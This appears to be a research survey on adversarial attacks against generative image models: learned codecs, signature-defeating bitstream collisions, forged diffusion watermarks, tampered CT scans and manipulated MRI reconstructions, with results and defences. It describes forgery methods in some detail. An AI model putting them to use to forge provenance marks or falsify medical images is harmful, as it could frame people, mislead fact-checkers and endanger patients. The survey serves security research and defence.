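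If the attacker only wants to damage the picture, a wrong guess about the codec or its settings matters less. Kovalev and colleagues found that perturbations designed for one quality setting of JPEG AI also worked on other settings of the same version, especially higher ones, and to some extent on other versions. Chen and Ma found that relatively little carried over between codecs with different architectures. Neither group tested whether a chosen replacement picture survives a change of encoder. It probably survives less often than simple damage does. When Sabour's group tried altered images on other classifiers, the images often caused errors, but usually not the intended one.

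The third premise is easy to satisfy with a picture of kittens, because people often pass on pictures from strangers. One altered picture should also work on everyone who uses the same codec. But the sender's software has to encode the exact pixels the attacker prepared. A website that shrinks uploads, or an app that crops them, changes the encoder's input.

Surveillance is a much harder case. The attacker usually can't supply a file and would have to produce the right pixel values by changing the scene in front of the camera with clothing, printed patterns or light. The camera's angle, the weather and the lens interfere with this. Unless the attacker can feed video directly into the system, the surveillance attack is weak at this step, although its success would benefit the attacker most.

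### Damaging a picture and replacing it

The sender has never seen the unaltered picture of the kitten, so the altered one only has to look worth sharing. The sender may accept some grain or smudging, but less of it in a contract, where noise shows up on the white paper.

Most published attacks on codecs only damage the output. Chen and Ma searched for the change that moves the reconstruction furthest while keeping the mean squared change to the input below 0.0001. That is about 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see. They measured how much the codec amplified the change, in decibels:

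$$\Delta\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|G(x^*) - G(x)\|_2^2}{\|x^* - x\|_2^2}$$

As before, $G$ encodes and decodes an image, and $x^*$ is the altered version of $x$. A value of 10 means the squared change in the output is ten times that in the input, and 20 means a hundred times. Over 24 standard test photographs, the eight codecs averaged between about 10 and 21, and the decoded pictures had obvious blotches and false textures. By contrast, the codecs tended to suppress random noise of the same strength.

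Kovalev's group ran six attacks on ten codecs, including versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 of JPEG AI. JPEG AI held up relatively well. Some attacks that badly damaged an older codec hardly affected it, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Attacks that calculated their effect on brightness alone did more harm to JPEG AI. Each version has a simpler form and a more complex one that compresses better, and the simpler form was more robust. A codec that decodes with a diffusion model did worst.

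These results are encouraging for the standard, but all the versions tested predate the published one. The researchers also computed the attacks against the core network and then tried them on the full codec with its extra processing tools, so an attacker who took those tools into account might do better.

None of these attacks would help the attacker in the kitten scenario, because they only damage the picture and the attacker needs it to show a request for money. Damage is enough for a saboteur, or for somebody who wants to make a particular picture useless. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) also recommends such attacks to engineers as stress tests, because they reveal where a codec is unstable, which is useful even if nobody attacks it. Chen and Ma found that compressing the same picture 50 times in a row with a learned codec, as may happen to images that people keep editing and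 reposting, caused damage much like that from an attack. Training the codec on adversarial examples greatly reduced both kinds of damage.

In an appendix, Chen and Ma also tried to produce chosen content. With handwritten digits, they could make the decoded picture look more like a chosen digit than like the original. They considered this impractical for whole photographs, which have too many pixels to control at once, so they targeted the part that matters to a viewer. In street scenes, they marked a car's number plate and allowed only slight changes elsewhere. The characters on the decoded plate became closer to the ones they had chosen. They showed example pictures but gave no success rate. This may still be the more useful result for an attacker, because changing one digit of an account number is far easier than turning a picture of a kitten into a letter.

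Attackers could not replace an entire photograph until 2026. *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) explains why this is so hard. A good codec returns nearly what it received, so $G(x) \approx x$ for ordinary pictures. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the kitten picture and 0.9 in the picture the attacker wants, and the attacker may change it by at most 0.08. If the attacker raises it to 0.28, the codec outputs about 0.28 as well. To output 0.9, the codec would have to amplify the change almost ninefold. The standard search shifts every pixel toward its wanted value in this way and gets stuck with a faint trace of the wanted picture in both the input and the output.

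Learned codecs do amplify some inputs that strongly, but those inputs occupy narrow regions that are hard to find and easy to overshoot. Liang's group solved this by starting the search with large steps, which can reach such a region, and halving the step size after each fifth of the run so that the search can settle there. They tested it on four codecs with 22 source photographs and two target photographs. With changes of up to 0.10 per pixel, the typical error between the decoded picture and the target was 0.07 to 0.12 per pixel, depending on the codec. The decoded pictures showed the general content of the target with a fair amount of noise. This is a much more complete conversion than the half-converted faces from NVAE, and it is hard to reconcile with the rough proportionality between distortion and success that Tabacof's group measured on small models.

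Damaging a picture takes tens or hundreds of steps, but replacing it with another usually took thousands or tens of thousands. Liang and colleagues compare the computation needed to replace a single picture to that needed to train a small model. On one codec, extra steps barely helped until the permitted change was large enough. The attack also enlarged the compressed files, which a sender might well notice. With changes of up to 0.08, the files grew to about 6, 9 and 24 times their normal size on three codecs, and the fourth codec failed to finish encoding within five minutes.

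Both targets were also photographs, whereas a payment request needs legible words and numbers. A typical error of 0.1 per pixel may be tolerable in a landscape but not in an account number, though large lettering would probably stay readable. Nine years after Kos and colleagues described the kitten scenario, producing a readable payment request is still untested on realistic codecs.

The replacement is also fragile. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, three of the same researchers, Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), added random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel to the altered pictures before encoding. The noise alone undid a good part of the manipulation on all three codecs they tried. Ordinary resizing or resaving on the way to the sender might do the same. An attacker who knows exactly what processing to expect can design the alteration to survive it, but the kitten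 picture's route from web page to encoder is seldom that predictable.

### Errors that nobody notices

Conventional compression fails visibly. A heavily compressed JPEG looks blocky, and a viewer who can't quite read a number knows not to rely on it. Learned codecs can fail without any such sign. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) shows a photographed number whose first digits change from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664 after compression with HiFiC, a codec that uses a GAN to fill in detail. The altered number is crisp and legible, and Google's text-recognition software also read the wrong digits. A JPEG of the same file size was hard to read, so in this case it was less likely to mislead a viewer.

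Hofer and Böhme use the word "miscompression" for an error that would lead a person to describe the picture differently. They inspected 552 compressed images and found miscompressions in all five codecs they examined, mostly in small details. For example, a car's brake lights went out, the cross vanished from a church tower, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones, which mean something else to a driver. They did not measure how often this happens, but they noticed that pictures of a single large object on a plain background are less affected. They conclude that neural compression is not ready for public surveillance or autonomous driving, and they worry that the case for JPEG AI mentions both.

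This strongly supports the fifth premise. A receiver can't rely on signs of poor quality to spot the substitution, because there may not be any. The attacker also has an excuse, since one wrong digit could always be a codec error. But the evidence covers only details, so it doesn't show that a receiver would accept a kitten-lover's sudden request for money, which they might question on its content alone.

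An older case shows how long such errors can go unnoticed. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine and found that the areas printed on some rooms had changed. The digits in the copy were sharp, and he noticed the error only because a large room was labelled with a smaller area than its neighbour. To save space, the machine's compression method, which used no neural network, stored one small image for each shape on the page and reused it for shapes that were similar enough, so a 6 could come out as an 8. Offices had been using the affected machines for years before Xerox issued a software update.

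The Xerox case shows that people and companies accept a clean-looking copy without checking it against the original, even for invoices and plans, where a wrong digit matters. No attacker was involved in that case, but one could rely on the same habit.

### Decoding the file before sending it

The sender could detect this attack, because whoever encodes a picture has the original and can also run the decoder. The sender could decode the file, see a payment request where the kitten should be, and not send it. Software can run this check on every picture, though people will not do it by hand each time.

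Chen and Ma already used a version of this idea. Their method makes eight flipped and rotated copies of a picture, encodes and decodes each, and keeps the result closest to the original. It reduced the amplification of an attack from 13.8 to 8.6 decibels on one widely used codec. But the method takes several times as much computation, and Liang, Pun and Lin note that an attacker who knows all the transformations can design a perturbation that survives them.

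Their own method corrects the picture as well as checking it. Before encoding an input $x^*$, the software looks for a small correction $\delta$ that minimises

$$R(x^* + \delta) + \lambda\, D\big(x^*,\, G(x^* + \delta)\big)$$

where $R$ is the file size and $D$ the difference between two pictures. The reference in $D$ is the picture as the software received it. This is an advantage that defenders of classifiers don't have. If someone has altered a photograph of a dog so that a classifier sees a kangaroo, the defender has no record of the right answer. The right answer for a codec is its input.

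An attacker needs hundreds of steps to find an adversarial example, but a single correction step is often enough to leave the region where the codec misbehaves. In a test on five codecs, an attack that changed pixels by up to 0.06 left a typical error of 0.32 per pixel in the decoded picture. One correction step reduced this to about 0.06, even when the attacker designed the perturbation with the defence in mind. Against the attack that replaces a whole photograph, one step reduced the typical error from 0.16–0.23 to 0.06–0.08. The attacker in that test did not account for the defence, because doing so would have multiplied an already very large computation, so it is not known whether a determined attacker could get a chosen picture past it.

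The sender may not even need the correction step to guard against this attack. Because the attacker wants the output to look different from the input, software that decodes the file and measures the difference could catch a replacement of the whole picture with a crude threshold. The attacker can't get under the threshold without giving up most of the replacement. A few altered digits barely affect the average error, so to catch them the software would have to compare the two pictures region by region. Even that comparison could miss a change if the receiver uses a different decoder from the one the sender checked.

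The objection is good, but it only shows that a careful codec could check its output, not that codecs do so by default. The core part of the ISO standard leaves the encoding process open, so it doesn't require a check, and a cheap camera has little computing power to spare for decoding every frame. The fifth premise is probably true of a sender who uses a basic encoder, but a software developer could make it false with moderate effort.

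The check also helps less in a surveillance system whose receiver is a program, because a picture can be close enough to the original for a person and still mislead software. Liang, Pun and Lin tested pictures that a classifier recognised correctly before a codec compressed and decoded them. After decoding, the classifier's accuracy was 0.4%. The correction step, which in this test also took the classifier's own error into account, raised it to only 28%.

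### Semantic communication

Engineers are also developing systems in which the first premise holds by design. In semantic communication, the sender and receiver share a trained encoder and decoder designed to convey the meaning of a message without reproducing every bit. Often a single network replaces both the compression and the radio coding by turning a picture directly into a signal. The receiver's network then turns the noisy signal back into a picture, or directly into an answer such as "pedestrian ahead".

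Attacks become easier in some ways when a compressed message is sent by radio to a system designed to tolerate small differences. An ordinary digital link can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the file, which the receiver recomputes to detect changed bits. A system that tolerates small differences can't use this check because it has no exact file to verify. The sender can test the signal by decoding it before transmission, but the test is less reliable because the sender can't know what noise the radio channel will add. The attacker also may not need to supply the input, since anyone with a transmitter nearby can add a weak signal to the one the receiver picks up.

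In *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) simulated both routes. They perturbed the image before the encoder, the radio signal before the decoder, or both at once, and used a classifier to test whether the meaning had been preserved. The attacks could change the meaning while keeping the reconstruction close to the original, and combining the two routes worked best. The attacks also did more harm than conventional jamming, which overwhelms the signal with noise.

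The motive is clearer here than in the kitten scenario. A military or industrial opponent would often prefer a plausible false message to jamming, because jamming alerts the receiver that something is wrong. But such systems are mostly still at the research stage, and a simulated attacker can match the timing and strength of a radio signal far more precisely than a real one.

### Making files larger

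An attacker may also target a codec without caring what the receiver sees. *MALICE* (Liu, Wu et al., 2022) considers an attacker who wants to fill up a device's storage or clog its network connection until the service fails. The attacker looks for a nearly invisible change to the input that makes the compressed file as large as possible.

The attack exploits the model that predicts how likely each value in the code is. A value with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a value that the model expects half the time costs 1 bit, while one that it expects once in 1,024 times costs 10. Pushing the code towards values that the model considers rare makes the file grow, even if the picture hardly changes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph whose file grew 40-fold. These are the average increases over 24 photographs for four of the six codecs they attacked:

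| How the codec predicts code values | Full knowledge, lowest quality | Full knowledge, highest quality | No knowledge, highest quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prediction for each value | 1.6× | 2.5× | 1.5× |
| Adds a summary of the picture | 4.5× | 6.6× | 1.9× |
| Adds the neighbouring values as well | 56× | 17× | 1.9× |
| The same, with a more elaborate encoder and decoder | 2.8× | 8.6× | 1.8× |

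The codecs with the crudest predictions were the most robust. Liu and colleagues think this is because the attack relies on the codec's own estimate of file size, so it works better when that estimate is more accurate. The largest increase in file size, 56-fold, came at the lowest quality setting, where the normal file is very small. Without access to the model, the attacker could not double the average file size. For that test, Liu and colleagues designed the perturbations on a substitute network that imitates ordinary JPEG, and they expect that a better substitute would do more damage.

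Other attacks also make files larger as a side effect. Chen and Ma's perturbations were meant only to change the picture, but they increased file size by 4% to 18% on most codecs and more than doubled it on one.

An attacker's motive to enlarge compressed files depends on who pays for the extra bits. If the attacker uploads the pictures, the gain is modest, because in practice the perturbation survives only in a lossless or nearly lossless file, which may well be as large as the enlarged file the codec produces. Uploading more pictures would be simpler. The attack makes more sense when one picture is sent to many people, because the operator pays for the extra bits with every delivery. It also makes more sense when the codec takes so long on one picture that it delays the others in the queue, as the codec that failed to finish within five minutes would.

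Unlike a substituted message, an oversized file is easy to detect. A service can set a limit on bits per pixel and use a conventional format for anything above it. The correction step that Liang, Pun and Lin proposed helps less here than it does with picture quality. Against an attacker who knew about it, the step lowered the average from 18 bits per pixel to about 12, although on one recent codec it lowered the figure from 14 to little more than 1.

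## Forging evidence, signatures and marks of origin

Kos and colleagues suggested that a forger might want the same digit in different handwriting, but they did not develop or test the idea. For example, suppose a bank scans cheques with a learned codec, keeps only the compressed copies, and examines the handwriting on them when a customer disputes a payment. A forger could write a cheque in their own hand and add marks that make the stored copy show the customer's handwriting. But the forger would have to control the exact pixel values in the bank's scan, and could get the same result by imitating the customer's writing with a pen or with a model of their own.

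Forgery here means exploiting someone else's model to make a person or program accept a false item as genuine. Forgers can usually make a fake more easily with their own model, which involves no adversarial example. They therefore have a reason to exploit someone else's model only when it can supply something they can't make, such as another person's signature or a company's watermark.

### Fakes from the forger's own model

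Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that a forger can alter medical scans without manipulating anyone else's generative model. They trained two GANs on public lung scans. Each one fills in a small cube cut from a scan so that it matches its surroundings, one with cancerous tissue and the other with healthy tissue. Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 30 had cancer added and 30 had it removed.

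According to the paper's summary, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. The detailed per-patient results support the first figure but give 90% for the second. Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours according to the summary, or 70% and 90% according to the results section. In both sets of figures, the warning helped mainly against added tumours.

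Mirsky and colleagues list motives that include insurance fraud, sabotaging research and driving a political candidate out of an election. Insurance fraud is perhaps the most convincing, because patients who add a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan risk nobody's health and may receive a large payout. But all of these schemes require the forger to change files on a hospital's network. Mirsky's group showed that this was possible by connecting a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital that did not encrypt its scans in transit. Someone with that access can replace the file directly and does not need an adversarial example.

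As a defence, they most strongly recommend having the scanner sign each scan digitally. The standard file format for scans already allowed for signatures, but they had not seen any hospital system use them. A forger without the scanner's key cannot sign a fake, however realistic it looks. To get past this check, the forger would need a fake that an existing signature already covers.

### Two pictures behind one signature

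Software signs a file by computing a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signing the hash with the signer's secret key. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so the signature commits the signer to one file. But some systems compress a picture before hashing it. The signature then covers the compressed file, so it commits the signer to one picture only if no other picture compresses to the same file.

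Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) showed in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* that learned codecs can break this condition. They produced collisions, which are pairs of visibly different pictures that compress to exactly the same file. Any codec that discards detail has collisions, but two pictures that share a JPEG file normally differ only in noise or fine texture.

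They describe two ways to abuse a collision. An attacker can swap the original picture for a fake without changing the hash, or a signer can later deny having signed the original and claim to have signed the other picture. But the compressed file the two pictures share decodes to only one picture, so anyone who opens it sees no change. A swap would work mainly where people keep uncompressed pictures and verify them by recompressing them and comparing hashes, as with a registry that stores hashes but no pictures.

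Denial is the more interesting motive because the attacker is the signer. They can prepare both pictures in advance, sign the file, and produce the second picture when they want to get out of the agreement. They don't have to trick anyone into using the altered picture, and they probably have a copy of the codec, so the white-box assumption is easy to meet.

The method is a latent attack with a stricter goal, because two files match only if every number in their codes rounds to the same value. Madden and colleagues start from a source picture and move its unrounded code towards that of a target picture. Standard searches either stalled before the files matched or turned the source into a copy of the target. They solved this by letting the search change only every third row of pixels. The unchanged rows keep the source recognisable, and the search stops as soon as the files match.

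They tested two simple codecs and a stronger one, which also stores a short summary of each picture to improve its predictions. These are the success rates over three sets of photographs:

| Quality setting | Two simple codecs | Stronger codec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest files) | 100% | 5–33% |
| 2 | 100% | 4–17% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 32–94% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% |

The attack never succeeded against JPEG. Pictures that collided on one of the simple codecs also collided on the other 90% to 97% of the time, but never on the stronger codec.

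Madden and colleagues point out that these codecs produce smaller files than JPEG only below setting 5, so the vulnerable settings are the ones people have a reason to use. That is true for photographs sent over a crowded network, but somebody archiving signed contracts or identity documents would more likely choose a higher quality setting, where the attack failed. The attack was also much less effective against the stronger codec than against the simple ones, and the experiments did not include JPEG AI.

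The altered pictures were visibly noisy, but a viewer would still recognise the source picture. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.71 to 0.75 against the source and 0.11 to 0.18 against the target. The noise weakens the signer's denial, because the signer would have to explain why a speckled picture has exactly the same compressed file as a clean contract.

Madden's group also offers a theoretical reason why learned codecs are more exposed than conventional ones. If pixel values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two pictures that collide in a conventional codec can differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per pixel. For a learned codec the limit is $\sqrt{2}\,C$, where $C$ is the largest factor by which the distance between two pictures can exceed the distance between their codes. However, two unrelated pictures also typically differ by $\sqrt{2}$ on this scale, so the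 first limit rules out very little at its loosest. The failed attacks on JPEG are better evidence that conventional codecs are less exposed.

As a defence, they propose running part of the codec in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. They discovered it after noticing that the attack failed unless they switched off a reduced-precision mode on their graphics cards. In half precision, the attack's success rate fell to zero for all three codecs at the lowest quality setting. But they tested the defence only against the original attack, not against an attacker who adapts to it.

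The attack aims at the target's unrounded code, so a tiny arithmetic error can push a number near a rounding boundary onto the wrong side. An attacker could leave more room for error by aiming at the middle of each rounding interval instead. Nobody has shown that this works, but half precision may only be making the search harder, as gradient masking did in several failed defences of classifiers.

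A signing system can avoid the problem without relying on arithmetic. It can hash the uncompressed picture, or its rules can state that the signature covers whatever the file decodes to and require the software to show the signer the decoded picture before signing. Collisions are therefore a reason to design such systems carefully, but a forger can exploit them only where the designers overlooked the problem.

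### Copying a watermark onto a real photograph

Watermarks are another kind of evidence that attackers can forge. A watermark is a hidden signal that a company puts into the images its model generates so that a detector can recognise them later. A forger adds this signal to a picture that the company's model never produced. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, and watermarking is the main technique for images. The more common worry is that someone will remove the mark and present a generated image as real.

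The most closely studied target is a family of watermarks that hide a signal in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. With a suitable sampling method, the same noise and prompt always give the same image, and anyone can run the process backwards to estimate the noise from a finished image. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading uses an encrypted message to choose the range each noise value comes from. By default, this choice sets the value's sign. The message can identify the user who requested the image. In both schemes, the detector estimates the starting noise and looks for the hidden pattern.

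Running an image backwards requires no secret, and Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, built a forgery on that fact. The attacker takes one watermarked image, uses an unrelated public model to estimate its starting noise $\tilde{z}_w$, and then looks for a change to a real photograph that leads back to the same noise:

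$$\min_\delta \|I(z_c + \delta) - \tilde{z}_w\|_2$$

Here $z_c$ is the photograph's latent representation, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $I$ is the backward process. This is also a latent attack, with the backward process serving as the encoder. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key or access to the company's model or detector. In Müller's example, a user called Alice asks a service for a picture of a diving cat, and the attacker copies its watermark onto a photograph of the moon landing. The detector then wrongly identifies the photograph as an image Alice generated.

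They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's model and tested the attack on 100 pairs of images for each target. After 150 steps, the detectors accepted these shares of the altered photographs:

| Company's model | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% |

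The Gaussian Shading results are more impressive because that detector's threshold allows only one false alarm in a million, while the Tree-Ring threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images as watermarked. The Gaussian Shading detector also identified the right user from a pool of 100,000. Müller and colleagues found that the attack transfers best between models whose autoencoders behave similarly, which fits the low figure for FLUX.1.

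The forgery somewhat reduces image quality. After 150 steps, the altered photograph typically differed from the original by about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues attribute this mainly to slight shifts in edges, which cause large pixel differences that a viewer may not mind. The attacker can also exclude faces and text from the alteration, since viewers would notice distortion there, and paste their original pixels back in.

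In a second version of the attack, the forger uses the recovered noise to generate a new picture from a prompt of their choice. The forger's own model makes the picture, as in CT-GAN, but the picture carries the watermark of somebody else's model. With a single attempt per image, this fooled Gaussian Shading in 66% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) repeated the attack against Tree-Ring on free cloud hardware. The detector accepted five of the six forgeries, each of which took about five and a half minutes. Six trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the attack can be done with little time or money.

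Other papers have confirmed that these watermarks can be forged. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports that marks copied onto another image passed Tree-Ring's detection in 92% to 97% of cases and Gaussian Shading's in every case, when the attacker and the watermark's owner used the same model. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another forgery method that works against both schemes.

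In these attacks, the manipulated output is noise rather than a picture. The detector recovers the noise by running a generative model in reverse, and the forger controls what it recovers. As in the other cases, the forger alters an input so that a generative model produces a chosen result that somebody relies on.

### Who gains from a false mark

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions attackers who forge marks to blame a company for harmful content or to make an authentic photograph look AI-generated. The second kind of forgery adds to the liar's dividend, the advantage that dishonest people gain when the public knows that any picture could be fake. A forged Gaussian Shading mark can also incriminate an individual user, and the attacker needs only one picture that the user generated and posted to forge it.

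In each case, forgery gets the attacker something that is hard to get otherwise. A politician can call an embarrassing photograph a fake, but a positive result from the AI company's own detector makes that claim much more persuasive. Someone who wants to blame a company for an obscene image could ask its service for one, but the service may refuse, and the company would have a record of the request. To frame another user without a forged mark, the attacker would probably have to break into that user's account.

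A recent case suggests that people give a detector's verdict a lot of weight. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, which looks for the company's own watermark, to anyone with an account. The British fact-checker Full Fact found that the tool labelled five apparently genuine photographs from politicians as made or edited with Google's AI. One showed a Welsh election candidate with supporters. Full Fact's own staff assumed that someone had lightly edited that picture, until the candidate's team insisted that they had used no AI. After Full Fact reported the problem, Google changed the public tool's verdict on all five to "Unsure".

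These were probably ordinary errors, not attacks, but they show that a false mark can make even professional fact-checkers doubt a real photograph, at least for a while. Google's change also reduces what a forger can gain, because "Unsure" is a much weaker accusation, but it makes the detector less useful for exposing fakes.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) is Google's own account of its watermark, which the company had by then put on more than ten billion images and video frames. The paper's threat model includes forgery, described as wrongly attributing a potentially incriminating item, and lists adversarial examples as one tool for it. SynthID adds its signal to the finished image, not to the starting noise, so Müller's attack does not apply directly. A forger would instead have to make the detector respond to an unmarked image, which is close to the familiar problem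 of fooling a classifier.

### Tying the mark to the picture

Müller and colleagues showed why the simplest response to forgery, requiring a closer match before accepting a watermark, fails for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. A useful watermark has to survive compression, cropping and noise. Genuine images that have gone through such processing match no better than the forgeries do, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject these genuine images.

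In *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for traces of the forger's model instead. They argue mathematically that a forger whose model differs from the company's can't recover the starting noise exactly, however much computation they use. The remaining error follows a pattern, which a detector can check for before it looks for the watermark. But the argument doesn't apply when the forger uses the company's own model, and many companies publish theirs. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the check against a forger who had the company's model, and both let through at least 92% of the altered photographs. One version did better when the forger used a different model, but it also wrongly flagged about 96% to 98% of genuine watermarked images after blurring.

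A more promising approach ties the watermark to the picture's content. The design by Wang's group keeps the watermark in the signs of the noise values and stores a 128-bit summary of the content in their sizes. A forger who copies the noise copies the summary too. When the detector checks the marked moon landing, the summary describes a diving cat, so the detector rejects the image and reports a forgery. That report helps a falsely accused photographer more than a plain "no watermark" would.

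Wang and colleagues added this step to two recent watermarks that outsiders cannot detect. Without it, the watermarks accepted 98% to 100% of forgeries on real photographs. With it, they accepted none, reported 98% to 100% as forged, and still accepted at least 99% of genuine images. An earlier design that ties the mark to the content accepted up to 55% of the forgeries. Each of these figures comes from about 100 forged photographs, and the extra step roughly doubles the time it takes to generate an image.

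The design did less well against newly generated pictures. It accepted under 2% of them when the prompts were ordinary photo captions, 10% to 13% with a second set of prompts, and about a quarter when the forger's prompt closely resembled the original one. An attacker who wants to discredit a particular photograph might therefore ask the service for a similar scene and copy the mark from the result.

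The design's security also requires that the forger can't query the detector and doesn't know the network that computes the summaries. A public tool like Google's would break the first condition, because a forger could keep adjusting a picture until the detector accepted it. *PP-Mark* proposes a watermark that anyone can verify, and reports that its detector responded to fewer than 1% of forgeries. But those forgeries carried marks copied from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading images, so the result is weak evidence that *PP-Mark*'s own mark is hard to copy.

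Gowal and colleagues also train their watermark to depend on the image, so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another. They suggest that a company could store a compact fingerprint of every image it generates and accept a mark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. A real photograph of the moon landing with a forged mark would fail this check, because no stored fingerprint would resemble it. However, storage costs money and chance matches increase as the collection grows, so the company may have to delete old fingerprints.

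Signed metadata offers a check that doesn't depend on a neural network. The C2PA standard, from an industry coalition, attaches a signed record of origin to a file, and a forger can't produce a valid signature without the key. But anyone can remove the record, and ordinary software often does so by accident. A photographer who kept the signed original could use it to rebut a forged watermark, but the copies circulating online would probably carry only the false mark.

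## Corrupting reconstructions that later decisions depend on

A doctor reading a scan or an official deciding whether to evacuate a city often relies on data that a model has partly filled in. An attacker who can alter the model's input may be able to change what the doctor or official decides. The attacker needs to make the output wrong only where it affects the decision, as long as the rest is believable.

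Generative models suit this aim because they fill gaps with whatever their training data make likely, so their errors look like ordinary tissue or weather. *Hallucinations in Medical Devices* (2025) describes plausibility as one of the most complex aspects of such errors in clinical use. Users also usually have nothing to check the output against. A hospital has no original picture of the inside of a patient, and a forecaster can't check a forecast until the weather arrives, whereas someone who compresses a photograph can compare the decoded file with the original.

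### Reconstructing a scan from incomplete measurements

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which record how strongly coarse and fine patterns of light and dark are present in a slice of the body. Software then works out the picture. A complete set of measurements would take several hours, according to Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, so scanners skip many of them and patients spend only a few minutes inside. In symbols,

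$$y = Ax + e$$

where $x$ is the true picture, $A$ is the measuring process, $e$ is noise and $y$ is the resulting set of measurements. Because $y$ contains fewer numbers than $x$, many different pictures fit the same measurements, and the software has to choose one.

Classical methods choose by a general rule. They look for the picture that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Ax\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

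The first term keeps the picture consistent with the measurements. The second penalises unlikely pictures, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In total-variation minimisation, for example, $R$ adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so the method prefers smooth areas with few edges. Neural networks are instead trained on pairs of measurements and good pictures, from which they learn what bodies usually look like. Their pictures are sharper, but some of the detail comes from the training data rather than the patient.

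Super-resolution models, which enlarge small pictures, solve the same kind of problem with a different $A$. A model that enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction outputs 16 pixels for every pixel it receives. In principle, an attacker could alter a blurry picture of a number plate so that the enlarged version shows a different number, and an investigator would have no sharp original to compare it with.

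Incomplete measurements help the attacker. Suppose a small lesion of brightness 1 changes the measurements by only 0.02, because the scanner skipped most of the frequencies that would show it. To recover the lesion, a reconstruction method must amplify this trace fiftyfold. If an attacker adds the same trace to a healthy patient's measurements, the method will produce an image with a lesion that isn't there. A method that doesn't amplify such traces isn't vulnerable to this attack, but it will miss real lesions. Buğday's group cites mathematical results showing that better performance can make false details more likely.

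### Neural and classical methods compared

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT. They searched for a change $r$ to the picture that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the network. The search rewards damage to the reconstruction and penalises visible changes to the picture. Perturbations that were barely visible or invisible caused false structures in several networks. In one brain scan, a heart symbol that the researchers had drawn as a test detail gradually disappeared as they strengthened the perturbation.

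Weaker perturbations were sometimes more dangerous than stronger ones. For a network trained on heart scans, the weakest perturbation was invisible in the input and produced a false image that would be hard to dismiss, while the strongest ruined the reconstruction so thoroughly that a clinician would reject it. An attacker would therefore want to do much less than the maximum possible damage.

When Antun's group gave the same altered data to classical methods, the pictures hardly changed. The group concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. But it had designed the perturbations only against the networks, so the comparison was unfair to them.

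Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) corrected this in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. They trained more than 25 networks and designed separate perturbations for the networks and for total-variation minimisation, a classical method. In every setting, they found the networks at least as robust as the classical method. On simulated MRI scans of ellipses, the networks' errors were almost invisible even when the perturbation was 3% as large as the measurements. They suspect that training on noiseless measurements made some earlier networks unstable. Adding random noise during training was enough to stop one of their own networks from failing abruptly under attack.

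Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, ran a similar comparison on ten real knee scans. Perturbations designed for a neural network had little effect on a classical method, and vice versa, but each method did badly on the perturbations designed for it. The researchers did not rank the methods, because the search for a perturbation may miss the worst one, and may miss it by more for some methods than for others.

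These two replies seriously weaken the claim that neural networks are uniquely fragile, but an attacker who knows which method a hospital uses can still design a perturbation for it. Classical methods and networks also fail in different ways. In Genzel's knee scans, the classical reconstructions became blurred like an oil painting as the perturbation grew, which would warn a radiologist. The networks' images stayed sharp but showed tiny false vessels in the fatty tissue near the edge. The central region, which matters most for diagnosis, was largely unaffected.

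All three groups looked for the largest overall error, but someone who wants a false diagnosis needs a particular detail in a particular place. Buğday's group tried to produce one. They drew a short white line on a normal reconstruction, called the result $t$, and searched for a change $\delta$ to the measurements that minimises

$$\frac{\|m \odot (f(y+\delta) - t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (f(y+\delta) - f(y))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

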